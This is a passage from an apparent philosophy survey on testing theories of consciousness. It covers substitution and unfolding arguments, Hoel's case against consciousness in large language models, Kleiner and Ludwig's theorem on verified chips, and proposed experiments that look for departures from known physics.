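The second row of patterns is ordinary binary counting, written with the fastest-changing bit first. That bit flips with every coin, regardless of the other bits. The second bit depends only on itself and the first, and no later bit affects an earlier one. Hanson and Walker assigned the patterns in the first circuit at random, except for 000, and its bits turned out to depend on one another in both directions. Both tollbooths lift the barrier on the eighth coin, but when Hanson and Walker calculated phi with standard software, it was above zero in every state of the first circuit and zero in every state of the second.

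### Kleiner and Hoel's theorem

The same difficulty arises for most theories that predict experience from a system's internal workings, according to Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*. They describe an experiment by three maps:

- *obs* takes a physical system to the data sets that measurements on it could produce.
- *pred* takes a data set to the experiences that the theory allows, given those data.
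- *inf* takes a data set to the experience that the experimenter infers from it.

For a data set o, the theory's prediction, pred(o), usually comes from internal data, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter's inference, inf(o), usually comes from report data, such as a button press. The data set counts as falsifying the theory if inf(o) is not among the experiences in pred(o), although such a mismatch shows only that the prediction or the inference is wrong.

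A *substitution* replaces one system with another that gives the same report data but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Let o and o′ be the data from the two systems. The reports are the same, so inf(o) = inf(o′), but pred(o) and pred(o′) have no experience in common. The inferred experience can therefore belong to at most one of them, so the theory's prediction and the inference disagree about at least one of the systems. For example, hardly anyone would infer an experience from the movement of a barrier, but whatever an experimenter infers about one tollbooth, she has to infer about the other, so IIT's prediction will contradict her inference about one of them.

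A substitution can also occur within one human brain. On 40 trials of the 100-trial experiment, the participant's visual cortex responded to the face but she didn't press. Suppose the experimenter adds some trials with a blank screen, on which the participant's visual cortex doesn't respond and she doesn't press either. Her reports are the same on both kinds of trial, and the experimenter infers that she saw no face on any of them. But theory A implies that she did see a face on the 40 original trials and not on the blank-screen trials.

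Kleiner and Hoel then give two conditions under which there is a substitution for *every* possible report. First, the theory must be minimally informative, which means that for any data set there is another for which it makes an incompatible prediction. Second, the internal data and the report data must be independent, which means that for any report and any two sets of internal data, there are possible systems that combine the report with each set. They prove that if the data are independent, either "every single inference operation is wrong" or the theory is already falsified.

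Independence is a strong condition, and it is certainly false of living human brains, since a person with an inactive brain can't report anything. Kleiner and Hoel prove in an appendix that a weaker condition is enough, which requires only certain pairs of internal data to be compatible with the same report. They also intend the theorem to cover artificial systems. Programmers can add units to the hidden layers of a neural network or rewire them without changing its output, and a general-purpose computer can imitate either version.

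The first alternative in the theorem is less drastic than it sounds, because the proof shows only that, for each report, the theory and the inference disagree about at least one system. If IIT is true, the inference from "I see a face" to an experience of a face could be right for every human and wrong for a feedforward robot. Kleiner and Hoel would count this as a wrong inference, because they use one rule for all systems to infer experiences from reports. Someone who relies on the rule only for people can accept the theorem and still trust human reports.

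### When reports settle the prediction

Supporters of a theory can avoid substitutions by making its predictions depend on the reports. Suppose a person sees a face, according to some theory, if and only if she is disposed to say so. Replacing her inner workings with others that produce the same reports then cannot change the prediction. Kleiner and Hoel call this *strict dependence* and define it as the existence of a function from the report data to the internal data the theory uses.

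Their second theorem is that a theory implying strict dependence is either already falsified or impossible to falsify. Under strict dependence, each report comes with exactly one prediction and one inference, so a researcher can check whether the two agree for every possible report without running an experiment. Any disagreement means the theory has already failed, and if the two always agree, no result could count against it.

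Behaviourism, which equates consciousness with behaviour or dispositions to behave, clearly has this problem. Kleiner and Hoel think attention schema theory and some versions of global workspace theory have it too. If a workspace theorist says that people are conscious of exactly the information they can report, and her experiment uses reports to find out what they are conscious of, she will never find a mismatch between her theory and her results.

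Together, the two theorems imply that a theory is falsified if its predictions can vary freely while the reports stay the same, and untestable if the reports determine its predictions. Kleiner and Hoel allow for a middle case, "lenient dependency", in which reports constrain the internal data without determining them, but they knew of no existing theory that fits it.

Whether the second theorem applies to GNWT depends on how one reads the theory. If a supporter says that experience occurs when a certain brain network ignites, she is making a claim about the brain that is separate from what people report. Such claims can fail, as the missing second burst in the Cogitate experiment shows. But if she says that anything that makes information available for report is a workspace, whatever happens inside it, the theory's prediction can no longer differ from the reports.

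### Whether functionalists escape

Doerig and colleagues thought their argument did not affect functionalist theories. To show this, they sketched a feedforward version of the global workspace, in which each layer copies the information to the next and other parts of the network can read it from any layer. This network still broadcasts, so a functionalist who thinks broadcasting is enough for consciousness will count both it and a workspace with loops as conscious.

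Ganesh (2021) developed this point into a proof in *No Substitute for Functionalism*. Ganesh first notes that a change in the internal data need not change the prediction, and that a change falsifies a theory only if it makes the predictions incompatible. The proof concerns theories that Ganesh calls Level-1 functionalist, which define a system's states by how they lead to one another and to outputs, given each input, and ignore how the hardware stores them. In the tollbooths, having received three coins is the same state whether the circuit stores it as 101 or as 110.

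Level-1 theories have no substitutions. In a substitution, the two systems would give the same outputs for all inputs, so each state of one would match a state of the other with the same role. A Level-1 theory would have to assign the same experience to both states, but a substitution requires incompatible predictions.

The proof works only if "the same reports" means the same responses to every possible input. Both tollbooths keep the barrier down after three coins and after five. If an experimenter looks only at the barrier, she gets the same data from these two states, and a Level-1 theory that assigned different experiences to them would face a substitution. To tell the states apart, she has to insert more coins and see when the barrier lifts. So Ganesh's result protects a theory from substitution only if her evidence includes how the system would respond to every possible input. But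 such evidence also determines what a Level-1 theory predicts, which is strict dependence.

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) makes this complaint about Ganesh's reply and calls the resulting theories trivial. Hoel also extends the substitution argument to theories about programs. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it, so one can always replace a system's program with the shortest one without changing any output. If the replacement changes a functionalist's prediction, it is a substitution. If no such replacement ever changes the prediction, the prediction depended only on the outputs and not on the original program.

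Defenders of causal structure theories regard this as a reason to distrust the whole argument. Usher, Negro and colleagues, in *When philosophical nuance matters*, think that the unfolding argument proves too much. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by different procedures, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items and the other by splitting the list around a chosen item. Similarly, Ned Block's imagined robot "Blockhead" holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list, whereas a person thinks about what to say. Functionalists have usually held that mental states depend on the procedure, not just the results, so they can deny that Blockhead thinks. But if two systems with the same outputs must count as equally conscious, this kind of functionalism is as unscientific as IIT, and only behaviourism is left.

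Proponents of the unfolding argument have replied that a lookup table also realises a global workspace, if the workspace is defined by its function. Usher and colleagues object that the table behaves like a workspace but doesn't follow the same procedure. Their objection seems right. In a workspace, many processes use the same piece of information, which doesn't happen when a machine looks up an entry in a table.

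Usher and colleagues add that psychologists have made progress in finding out which procedures people use, for example by measuring reaction times, even though many procedures would give the same answers. This is a good reason not to ignore what happens inside a system, but it may not answer the fourth premise of the unfolding argument. Reaction times and brain recordings can show which procedure a brain follows, but the disagreement with IIT is about which procedures or structures accompany experience.

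### Whose reports count

The argument therefore depends largely on the experimenter's rule for inferring experience. Hanson and Walker recommend settling on this rule before asking whether a theory has been falsified. If the rule uses only what the tollbooths do, IIT is already false, because it distinguishes between two systems that do the same thing. If the rule uses the patterns of bits, IIT can be right about both tollbooths, but only because the experimenter has used phi, or something equivalent, to infer what she was supposed to be testing. Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory's prediction should change only if the inference does.

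Hanson and Walker mention a measure that meets this requirement, called group complexity. Calculating it begins with converting every circuit into feedforward form, so the measure is the same for both tollbooths. It could still fail a test, for instance if it rose when people fell asleep. They admit that it looks much too simple to capture what experience is like.

Usher and colleagues prefer to test theories on humans instead of on systems very unlike us, using reports, brain recordings and what people know of their own experience. Most people reason this way in everyday life. I trust your report of a headache partly because I have had headaches and you are built much as I am, and neither reason applies to a lookup table. Under this approach, an unfolded robot could not falsify IIT, because nobody would have established that its reports were evidence of experience.

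Kleiner and Hoel had rejected restricting the tests to humans. They say it implies that animals' behaviour carries no information about consciousness, although researchers study octopuses, whose nervous systems are very different from ours. This objection is too strong, because researchers can give less weight to the behaviour of systems that resemble us less without ignoring it. Their more serious objection is that experimenters can alter a human brain with magnetic pulses, so there may be substitutions among humans too. The 40 trials without a press are such a case, and the restriction doesn't remove it.

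In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply to those who appeal to their own experience. They argue that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable and so makes it epiphenomenal. If consciousness has no effect on what people say, reports about experience are untrustworthy. But IIT's axioms, such as the claim that every experience is unified, rest on such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory would have to give up the reasons for it.

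This argument doesn't show that experience does nothing, even if a system could give the same reports without it. In a human brain, looped circuits help produce the words "I see a face". If an experience is the cause-effect structure of those circuits, as IIT's supporters say, it isn't idle just because a feedforward circuit could have produced the same words. A match can likewise cause a fire that a lighter could have started. Herzog and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean that we can't tell from the words alone which kind of circuit produced them.

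### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel's paper, which first appeared in December 2025, applies the dilemma to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Hoel assumes that some theory of consciousness is true, informative and falsifiable, that widespread mismatches between predicted and inferred experience falsify a theory, and that certain replacements are possible. Hoel does not assume that brains are special or that any particular existing theory is correct.

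A basic language model's internal connection strengths stay fixed once it is trained and in use, so it computes a fixed function from the text it receives to the probabilities of what comes next. A feedforward network with a single hidden layer could approximate that function as closely as one likes, though it might have to be astronomically wide. A lookup table could list every possible input to this network with its output. All three systems would respond to text in the same way.

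Hoel begins with the lookup table. It has almost no internal processing, so a theory that counted it as conscious would have to rely entirely on its answers. The experimenter's inference relies on the same answers, so the theory would be trivial. Hoel therefore classes the table as non-conscious. A theory that counts the language model as conscious but not the table must rely on some property lost in the replacements, such as the model's many layers. But both systems give the same outputs, so the experimenter makes the same inference about both, and the theory fails by substitution. Hoel concludes that no informative theory which survives testing could count a language model as conscious, and that language models are therefore not conscious.

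This argument may not apply to humans, because they keep learning. Someone who hears the same joke twice usually reacts differently the second time, whereas a lookup table always gives the same response to the same input. A long-term substitute for that person would have to learn too, receive a record of her past with each input, or be continually rebuilt to match her. Hoel cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feedforward network cannot replace a looped network whose connections change with experience. So if a theory ties consciousness to continual learning, fixed systems like the table are no longer valid substitutes.

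Hoel adds that the theory would not be trivial either, because a brain can change without any immediate effect on behaviour. The person would have to be learning at every conscious moment, since a fixed system could take their place at any moment when they were not. Every experience might then have to leave some trace. In the basic case, a chatbot only seems to learn during a conversation, because the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model with each new message. Hoel presents continual learning as necessary for consciousness, not as sufficient, and does not extend the disproof to models during training.

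The argument's treatment of the lookup table is flawed. If the table outputs "I am conscious" and the experimenter takes such statements as evidence of consciousness, she will infer that the table is conscious. A theory that counts the language model as conscious and the table as unconscious conflicts with that inference. But Hoel also thinks the table is unconscious, so by his own account the inference is wrong and the theory is right about the table. If conflicting with the experimenter's inference is enough to refute a theory, it also refutes the theory that neither system is conscious, which conflicts with her inferences about both.

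Hoel could answer that the experimenter should look for evidence of learning as well as claims to be conscious, in which case neither the table nor the language model would pass. But this rule for inferring experience already favours theories based on learning, and researchers who think that experience depends on broadcasting or integration have no reason to adopt it. Hidden learning raises a further difficulty. To show that a learning-based theory is not trivial, Hoel describes two systems that behave the same way, only one of which is changing inside. The theory makes different predictions about the two systems while the experimenter makes the same inference about both, and this is the pattern that counted against other theories. Hoel answers that a theory can survive occasional mismatches but not universal ones, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how many such cases there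 are.

It is also unclear where a system ends. If the stored conversation counts as part of the chatbot, the chatbot changes with every message and may respond differently when asked the same question again. Hoel treats the stored text as an external input, because the model itself would give the same probabilities if it received the same text. But we could also treat the second unit of the looped parity network as an external store. A defender of the argument needs a reason to draw the boundary differently for brains and computers.

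The assumption that the true theory is testable matters even more. Hoel acknowledges that without it, the argument would show only that no informative and falsifiable theory could count language models as conscious. That would limit what scientists can find out, but the models might still have experiences. Illusionists would object to an earlier step, because they see nothing wrong with a theory that explains only why a system claims to be conscious. Hoel's conclusion may well be true, but Hoel gives no reason to believe it to someone who doubts that consciousness is fully open to experiment.

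### How this argument differs from the closure proof

Kleiner helped to write both the substitution argument and the closure proof, and both concern what reports can show. But they compare different things.

| | Closure proof | Substitution argument |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | All physical events | The reports and the theory |
| Varied | The theory of consciousness | The physical system |
| Rule for inferring experience | None | One rule for every system that gives the same report |
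| Conclusion | Theories that obey closure allow the same results | The theory and the rule disagree about at least one system |

The two systems in the substitution argument are physically different, so an engineer could tell them apart by opening them up, but she couldn't learn from this which was conscious.

The two conclusions are compatible. The comparison with a blank screen counts against A only if researchers assume that people who report nothing have seen nothing. The substitution argument shows what happens when they apply one such bridging assumption to every system. The closure proof shows why physical data alone can neither favour A over B nor force anyone to adopt that assumption.

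Someone can accept the closure proof but reject the substitution argument. For example, they might doubt that any machine could match a human in every response, including its timing, or they might refuse to treat a machine's reports as evidence. Neither objection affects the closure proof, because the proof doesn't involve replacing one system with another.

One can also accept the substitution argument alone, but this is less natural. Kleiner and Hoel assume that a system's physical configuration determines all the data, including the reports, and that experience makes no separate contribution. They say this distinguishes consciousness from temperature, which a thermometer measures independently of any data about particles. Ganesh objects that the thermometer's reading depends on the particles too.

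The mathematical step from substitutions to mismatches doesn't use this assumption. It requires only that two systems give the same report, so an interactionist dualist could accept it. She might believe that a soul moves the participant's finger and that a machine without a soul could press the button at the same moments. A theory that predicted experience from internal physical data would still have to predict the same experience for both or contradict what is inferred from the presses. But her own theory also makes distinctive physical predictions, as theory C does with its ten extra presses. Kleiner and Hoel leave such predictions out of their framework, and they name theories that make them as one of the two ways out of the dilemma.

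## Whether consciousness changes how a system behaves, and what follows for computers

Neither the closure proof nor the substitution argument applies to Theory C, on which experience adds ten button presses, because its supporters expect a conscious body to behave differently from what natural science implies. Kleiner's *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* had already given a formal test for recognising such theories. Every theory of consciousness relies on some physical theory, such as a theory of how nerve cells fire. The physical theory allows a set of trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states a system passes through over time. The theory of consciousness also allows a set of trajectories, but these contain experiences as well as physical states. If deleting the experiences leaves exactly the physical theory's trajectories, then the theory of consciousness describes the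 physical as closed.

Theory C fails this test, but Theory A, Theory B and IIT pass because all three are consistent with the physical trajectories that end in 60 presses.

Kleiner and the theoretical physicist Tim Ludwig later developed a contrasting idea in *The case for neurons* (2024). They call consciousness *dynamically relevant* if, roughly, a conscious system changes over time differently than a theory without consciousness predicts. They prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence (AI) systems running on present-day computer chips are not conscious.

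### A box in the trunk

Kleiner and Ludwig illustrate the idea with a theory of how a car moves around a parking lot. The theory predicts the car's path from its initial position and speed and from the forces on the steering wheel and pedals. It leaves out the car's load and the colour of its seats. A heavy box in the trunk would slightly change the car's path and could determine whether the car tips over in a sudden swerve. The load is therefore dynamically relevant with respect to this theory, but the colour of the seats is not, because the car takes the same path whatever their colour.

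What counts as relevant depends on the theory we start from, which Kleiner and Ludwig call the reference theory. For consciousness, the reference theory comes from neuroscience or another natural science and leaves consciousness out. Let T be a theory of consciousness and R a reference theory that it builds on. For a system in a given initial state, let k(T) be the physical part of its trajectory according to T, and k(R) its trajectory according to R. Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to T, with respect to R, if and only if:

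if the system is conscious at any point according to T, then k(T) ≠ k(R)

This must hold for every system that T covers and every initial state. Kleiner and Ludwig turn this into a claim about the world by supposing that there is a true theory of consciousness, whether or not anyone will ever know it. Consciousness is in fact dynamically relevant if the true theory implies that it is, with respect to at least one reference theory.

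Dynamical relevance requires a difference in every trajectory that includes experience, whereas a theory fails Kleiner's earlier test as soon as one physical trajectory differs. Suppose a dualist believes that experiences move people's fingers but that a computer could have experiences that don't affect it. Her theory violates causal closure without making consciousness dynamically relevant. Kleiner and Ludwig say that dynamical relevance follows whenever consciousness violates closure, and is therefore the easier assumption to accept. But dynamical relevance follows only if experience changes every system that has it. This matters for a theorem about computers because the definition excludes from the start a computer whose experiences have no effects.

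### The argument from measurement

Kleiner and Ludwig take dynamical relevance seriously mainly because of experiments like the masking task. Researchers can learn about experience from a measure of consciousness only if consciousness makes a difference to the data. The data are part of the participant's physical trajectory, so consciousness must make a difference to that trajectory. The same goes for conversations about experience, which depend on movements of the vocal cords. They conclude that if consciousness makes no such difference, the science of consciousness might not make sense.

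In the preprint of *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) argued that dynamical relevance "should be assumed to hold" and called their reason "very good, if not compelling". In the published version, they say only that it is plausible and "likely" a precondition for such experiments, and they state that they have not established it. They compare their result to no-go theorems in physics, such as Bell's theorem, which show that certain assumptions together rule something out. Such theorems are useful partly because they direct researchers to the assumptions.

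The argument from measurement uses "make a difference" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, experience makes a difference to the button presses if the participant presses when she sees the face and doesn't press otherwise. In the sense Kleiner and Ludwig define, her body must also depart from what the reference theory predicts. Temperature makes a difference to a thermometer's reading in the ordinary sense, because the mercury rises when the bath is hot, but the mercury's atoms still obey the laws of physics. Identity theorists and epiphenomenalists can likewise expect presses to vary with experience in a body that behaves just as physiologists describe. Measurement therefore requires that the data vary with experience, which is a weaker condition than dynamical relevance.

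Kleiner and Ludwig also say that consciousness should change how a system behaves over time if it offers any evolutionary advantage. But a trait can offer an advantage without departing from any physical law, as a heart does by pumping blood.

A stronger version of the argument uses the closure proof. For experiments to distinguish two theories of consciousness even when all the physical facts are known, at least one theory must change the physical account. This version is harder to answer, but it shows only what would have to be true for such experiments to succeed.

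### Why a verified chip could not be conscious

In principle, programmers could give an AI system an architecture closely modelled on the brain. Kleiner and Ludwig therefore look to the hardware for what distinguishes AI systems from brains. Engineers design and check this hardware so that it behaves exactly as specified.

Engineers check a chip in two stages. The first, functional verification, happens before manufacture. They use simulations, formal proofs and hardware emulators to make sure the design will carry out the specified computation. This stage has to account for quantum effects, since electrons can tunnel through a transistor's thin insulating layer and cause a leakage current. The second stage, post-silicon verification, tests the finished chips for faults.

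Let k(Q) be what quantum theory predicts for a chip, k(S) the computation that its specification prescribes, and k\* what the chip actually does. Square brackets mean that we translate a physical trajectory into the vocabulary of the specification, so that a pattern of voltages becomes a row of bits. If both stages succeed, then:

[k(Q)] = k(S) = [k\*]

The theorem is easiest to prove when the reference theory is the chip's specification. By the definition of dynamical relevance, a conscious chip would depart from that specification. But verification ensures that the chip follows it, so the chip is not conscious.

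Consciousness might instead be dynamically relevant with respect to some other theory, for example one about nerve cells or atoms. To cover these cases, Kleiner and Ludwig prove a lemma that dynamical relevance passes down from higher-level theories to lower-level ones. They assume that translating a lower-level theory's prediction into higher-level terms always gives the higher-level theory's prediction. A system that did exactly what the lower-level theory predicts would then also do what the higher-level theory predicts, so a conscious system that departs from the higher-level theory must depart from the lower-level one too. They treat quantum theory as the lowest level for practical purposes. If consciousness is dynamically relevant with respect to any of these theories, a conscious system must therefore depart from quantum theory.

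Verification does not exclude every such departure. Suppose that a chip treats any voltage below 0.3 volts as a 0, and that experience raises one voltage from 0.10 to 0.11. No bit changes, so the chip still does what its specification prescribes. To deal with such cases, Kleiner and Ludwig hold that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on what happens at the level of computation or above. The proof then goes as follows:

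1. Suppose that the chip is conscious in its actual trajectory, k\*.
2. Because of verification, k\* and k(Q) translate into the same computation.
3. The computation settles whether the system is conscious, so the system would also be conscious if it evolved exactly as quantum theory predicts.
4. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system evolves exactly as quantum theory predicts.

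The third and fourth steps contradict each other, so the assumption in the first step is false. This argument applies to any program that runs on a verified chip, whereas Hoel's argument about language models relied on replacing one system with another.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. Kleiner and Ludwig derive it from what people mean when they ask whether an AI system is conscious, which is whether its computational architecture is. But under their definition, a system is conscious in a computation if at least one trajectory with that computation includes experience, so other trajectories with the same computation may lack it. For example, someone might think that the chip is conscious with the voltage at 0.11 but would not be at 0.10.

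Supporters of IIT have a more general reason to reject the third step. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) explains that, according to IIT, consciousness depends on a system's physical connections, regardless of the program it runs. A conventional computer has low phi at every level of description, because even a simulated network runs on components such as a serial processor. IIT's supporters can therefore agree that such a computer is not conscious, but they could reach a different conclusion about a differently wired machine running the same program. The theorem is best understood as a claim about computations, and it leaves open whether a chip could have experiences that its program does not determine.

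### Imperfect chips, random numbers and quantum computers

One objection Kleiner and Ludwig discuss is that verification is never perfect, so real chips sometimes depart from their specifications. They reply that these errors are probably mostly random and so would allow little effect from consciousness, which should change what a system does in a regular way whenever the system is conscious.

This reply is plausible, but it replaces the strict equation in the proof with a judgement about what is likely. Engineers also test chips before anyone runs a particular AI model on them, so they could miss an effect that appears only while that model is running. Such an effect would have to be systematic and still go unnoticed by everyone who later found the chip giving wrong results, which seems unlikely if it changed many bits.

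Kleiner and Ludwig argue that the theorem allows deterministic systems to be conscious, contrary to another objection, which says the theorem must be wrong because it rules this out. Consciousness could affect a brain according to strict laws, and that brain would then be deterministic. The theorem applies to the chip because engineers have forced it to follow a formal system in which consciousness plays no part.

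Engineers could also build a chip whose specification gives only probabilities, such as a 50% chance that a certain bit is 1. Consciousness could then influence whether the bit is 1 on a given occasion without breaking the specification, provided that the probabilities stayed the same. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that this leaves enough freedom for the systematic effects they expect.

They are less certain about quantum computers, since nobody yet knows how engineers will verify them. Any method will probably have to refer to measurement, whose place in quantum theory is unclear. If consciousness is involved in measurement, as in the collapse proposal by Chalmers and McQueen, it might still affect how a verified quantum computer behaves. Otherwise, checking that the machine follows the quantum equations would rule out any effect of consciousness, as verification does for an ordinary chip.

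Some views tie consciousness to a particular kind of matter. Biological naturalists, for example, hold that only living systems are conscious. On such a view, a certain arrangement of matter may be impossible without consciousness, so consciousness seems to make a difference. An anonymous reviewer of the published paper asked whether the theorem would then absurdly imply that living tissue is not conscious.

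Kleiner and Ludwig reply that nobody designs and verifies living tissue, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They also deny that these views imply dynamical relevance. A biological naturalist makes a claim about which physical states go with experience, which leaves open whether experience affects how those states change. Consciousness does not become dynamically relevant just by being a condition for having a certain physical make-up, or by being grounded in that make-up. This second reply is hard to reconcile with what they say elsewhere about GNWT.

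### Two classifications of GNWT

Kleiner and Hartmann list GNWT among the theories that fit into the scientific account of physical events without altering it, but Kleiner and Ludwig think it implies dynamical relevance. They argue that organisms with a global workspace are conscious and organisms without one are not, so whether an organism is conscious affects how it processes information and therefore how it evolves over time.

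This argument compares organisms with different brains, but the definition requires comparing what one brain does with what the reference theory predicts for that same brain. GNWT is a claim about which brains and brain states are accompanied by experience. By the reasoning in Kleiner and Ludwig's reply to the reviewer, such a claim does not settle whether consciousness is dynamically relevant.

They could answer that whether consciousness is dynamically relevant depends on the reference theory. A reference theory that describes only local processing, with no broadcast, would predict that the response to a face fades in the visual cortex, whereas GNWT implies that in a conscious person the signal spreads to the frontal cortex. Consciousness would be dynamically relevant relative to this incomplete theory, just as the box in the trunk is relevant relative to a theory of an empty car. Kleiner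 and Ludwig seem to have something like this in mind when they describe the reference theory as covering brain functions that operate independently of consciousness.

But the theorem also needs the lemma, and another of their examples shows why it doesn't apply here. A charged capacitor loses its voltage through a resistor according to

V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/RC)

where V₀ is the initial voltage, R the resistance and C the capacitance. (R and C here are the usual symbols for a circuit, not theories.) If RC is one second, 37 percent of the voltage is left after one second. Now suppose that someone heats the resistor and its resistance rises by 10 percent. After one second, about 40 percent is left. Temperature is therefore dynamically relevant with respect to a circuit model that treats the resistance as fixed.

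Relevance does not always pass down. If it did, temperature would also be relevant with respect to quantum theory, and the hot resistor would depart from what quantum theory predicts. But a physicist who could apply quantum theory to every atom in the hot resistor would get 40 percent without adding anything to the theory. The lemma is valid, but it assumes that quantum theory and the circuit model fit together, and here they don't, because quantum theory gives 40 percent and the circuit model gives 37.

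The same is true of a brain theory without a broadcast. If GNWT is right about the brain and quantum theory holds there, quantum theory applied to the atoms of a conscious brain already implies the broadcast. A reference theory that leaves out the broadcast therefore disagrees with quantum theory, so the lemma does not apply, whereas one that agrees with quantum theory already contains the broadcast, so GNWT adds nothing to it. Neither case gives the dynamical relevance that the theorem requires.

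This holds for any physicalist theory that leaves quantum theory intact. In such a theory, a conscious brain evolves exactly as quantum theory predicts, whether consciousness is a workspace, a type of nerve activity or anything else made of ordinary matter. Where the lemma applies, consciousness is dynamically relevant only if the brain does not evolve that way. The two papers can therefore agree about GNWT only if "the physical account" means something different in each. Kleiner and Hartmann include in it everything that natural science determines, while the incomplete reference theory leaves some of that out.

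A similar conflict arises over emergence. Kleiner and Ludwig say some forms of weak emergence arguably imply dynamical relevance, because the higher-level property acts on the parts below it, but Kleiner and Hartmann count weak emergence as obeying closure. Strong emergence satisfies the definition of dynamical relevance if its new causal powers are at work in every conscious system. Kleiner and Ludwig count strong emergence among the physicalist options, but Kleiner and Hartmann say it is incompatible with physicalism.

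Kleiner and Ludwig distinguish IIT's mathematics from its metaphysics. The mathematics takes the physical trajectory as given, so consciousness is not dynamically relevant. But IIT's supporters also hold that experience is what fundamentally exists, and Kleiner and Ludwig infer that experience should then affect what happens. They wrote in the preprint that the mathematics therefore needs to be revised, and in the published version that it may need to be. The inference is doubtful. If physical descriptions are only descriptions of experience, as IIT's supporters think, quantum theory could describe experience accurately, and nothing would have to depart from quantum theory.

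Dynamical relevance is therefore a stronger and less metaphysically neutral assumption than Kleiner and Ludwig suggest. A physicalist can accept it only by changing quantum theory, for example by adding terms to its equations that depend on how conscious a system is. The physiological evidence for closure counts against such a change to the extent that it covers the brain. If physicists found such terms, the theorem would become much more interesting.

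### What the theorem leaves open about computers

Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that if an AI system states that it is conscious, the reason cannot be that it is conscious. If consciousness caused the statement, consciousness would be dynamically relevant, and by the theorem the system would not be conscious.

A functionalist need not accept this. She can hold that a conscious state of the system could be one of its computational states, and that this state could cause the statement while the chip followed its specification perfectly. Ma and Kanai (2026) defend a view of this general kind in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They hold that if consciousness is computational, it depends on how a system's physical states affect one another, including how they would respond if someone interfered with them. People can choose what to call a voltage, but once the engineering is fixed, the device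 determines whether that voltage opens a gate. A verified chip is an especially reliable example of this kind of causal organisation. Ma and Kanai do not conclude that any computer is conscious, and they leave open which kinds of organisation matter.

Someone can also doubt that computers are conscious without accepting dynamical relevance. Two of the 14 challenges to digital consciousness that Campero and colleagues classify also start from how engineers design the hardware. Landgrebe and Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions among brain, body and environment, whereas engineers build digital computers to suppress chaotic effects. Others suggest that consciousness needs analog processing, which can depend on details such as the exact timing of nerve signals, while digital computers are designed to ignore small physical differences. On either view, the brain could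 obey quantum theory completely and still do something that a digital chip does not.

Kleiner and Ludwig's assumption has one advantage over these alternatives: it implies new physics. If it is true, something happens in every conscious brain that quantum theory does not predict. However, the definition doesn't specify how large this departure is or in which cells it occurs, so physicists need a more specific theory to look for it in the laboratory.

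## Experiments that look for departures from known physics

A theory of consciousness escapes Kleiner and Hartmann's proof if it implies that some physical event differs from what accepted science predicts, as theory C does with its ten extra button presses. But the claim that experience makes some difference to the brain is too vague to test. Its proponents have to specify what changes, where, and roughly by how much.

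Three well-known proposals depart at least partly from known physics. Benjamin Libet suggested that a mental field acts on the cortex. David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen explore the idea that consciousness collapses quantum states. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness comes from a new kind of quantum collapse inside nerve cells.

### A mental field acting on the cortex

Libet thought that the activity of many nerve cells together produces a "conscious mental field". *Conscious Mind as a Field* (Libet, 1996) describes it as having subjective experience, unifying what billions of cells do separately, and affecting some of those cells in turn, as when a person decides to move. No instrument could detect the field directly, so scientists would have to infer it from its effects on behaviour.

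Some other field theories stay within known physics. *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields* (2016) mentions Johnjoe McFadden's view that the basis of consciousness is the electromagnetic field around neurons that fire together. Physicists already know how such fields act on charged particles, whereas Libet's field would have to differ from all known physical forces.

In *A testable field theory of mind-brain interaction* (1994), Libet proposed looking for the field with a piece of living cortex that has no nerve connections to the rest of the brain. Surgeons who were about to remove part of a patient's cortex as a treatment could first cut around and beneath a small slab of sensory cortex, sparing the blood vessels that enter it from the surface so that it stays alive. An experimenter would then stimulate the slab electrically and ask the awake patient whether she feels anything.

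Standard physiology implies that she will report nothing, because the slab can no longer send signals to the cells that control her speech. If Libet is right, the slab contributes to the field, and she might say that her hand is tingling. Such a report would also be evidence that the field acts on the brain, since something must have carried the information from the slab to her speech areas.

A positive result would need careful checking, because electric currents can cross a cut. Libet himself made this point about a 1947 experiment in which Roger Sperry made many vertical cuts in the part of a monkey's cortex that controls movement. The monkey's fine hand movements hardly changed, and Sperry concluded that the result did not support theories on which large electric fields coordinate movement. Libet replied that currents could have flowed above and below the cuts. Similar currents might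 carry a signal out of an isolated slab, so an experimenter would have to rule them out before claiming to have found a new force. A negative result would also be inconclusive, because cortex without its usual input may fall into something like a coma.

Libet called the test "elaborate and difficult, though feasible in principle". He still described it as possible in *Reflections on the interaction of the mind and brain* (2006), a year before he died. Nobody appears to have carried it out.

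### Consciousness as the cause of quantum collapse

An electron can be in a superposition, or combination, of two places. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how this state changes over time, never by itself reduces it to a single place. But anyone who measures the electron's position finds it in one place, so textbooks add that measurement collapses the superposition. They do not say exactly what counts as a measurement. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) explore the idea that collapse happens when a result reaches consciousness. They do not endorse it, and both have considerable sympathy with rival interpretations.

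Suppose a device registers the electron's position and a woman looks at the device. The device enters a superposition of two readings, and her eyes and early visual system then enter a superposition too. If nothing stopped this process, she would enter a superposition of two experiences. According to the theory, conscious states resist superposition, so at this point her brain, the device and the electron all collapse to one result. The chance of each result is given by the Born rule, as in standard quantum mechanics.

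The simplest version of the theory, on which conscious states can never be in a superposition, is known to be false because it implies that nobody could ever wake up. A quantum system changes between two states by passing through superpositions of them. At first, the chance that a measurement would find the new state grows with the square of the time since the last measurement. If we measure twice as often, each measurement has a quarter of the chance of finding the new state, but there are twice as many measurements, so the total chance of a change is halved. If we measured continuously, the system would never change. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect. A rule against all superpositions of conscious states would have the same effect as continuous measurement, so an unconscious person would stay unconscious.

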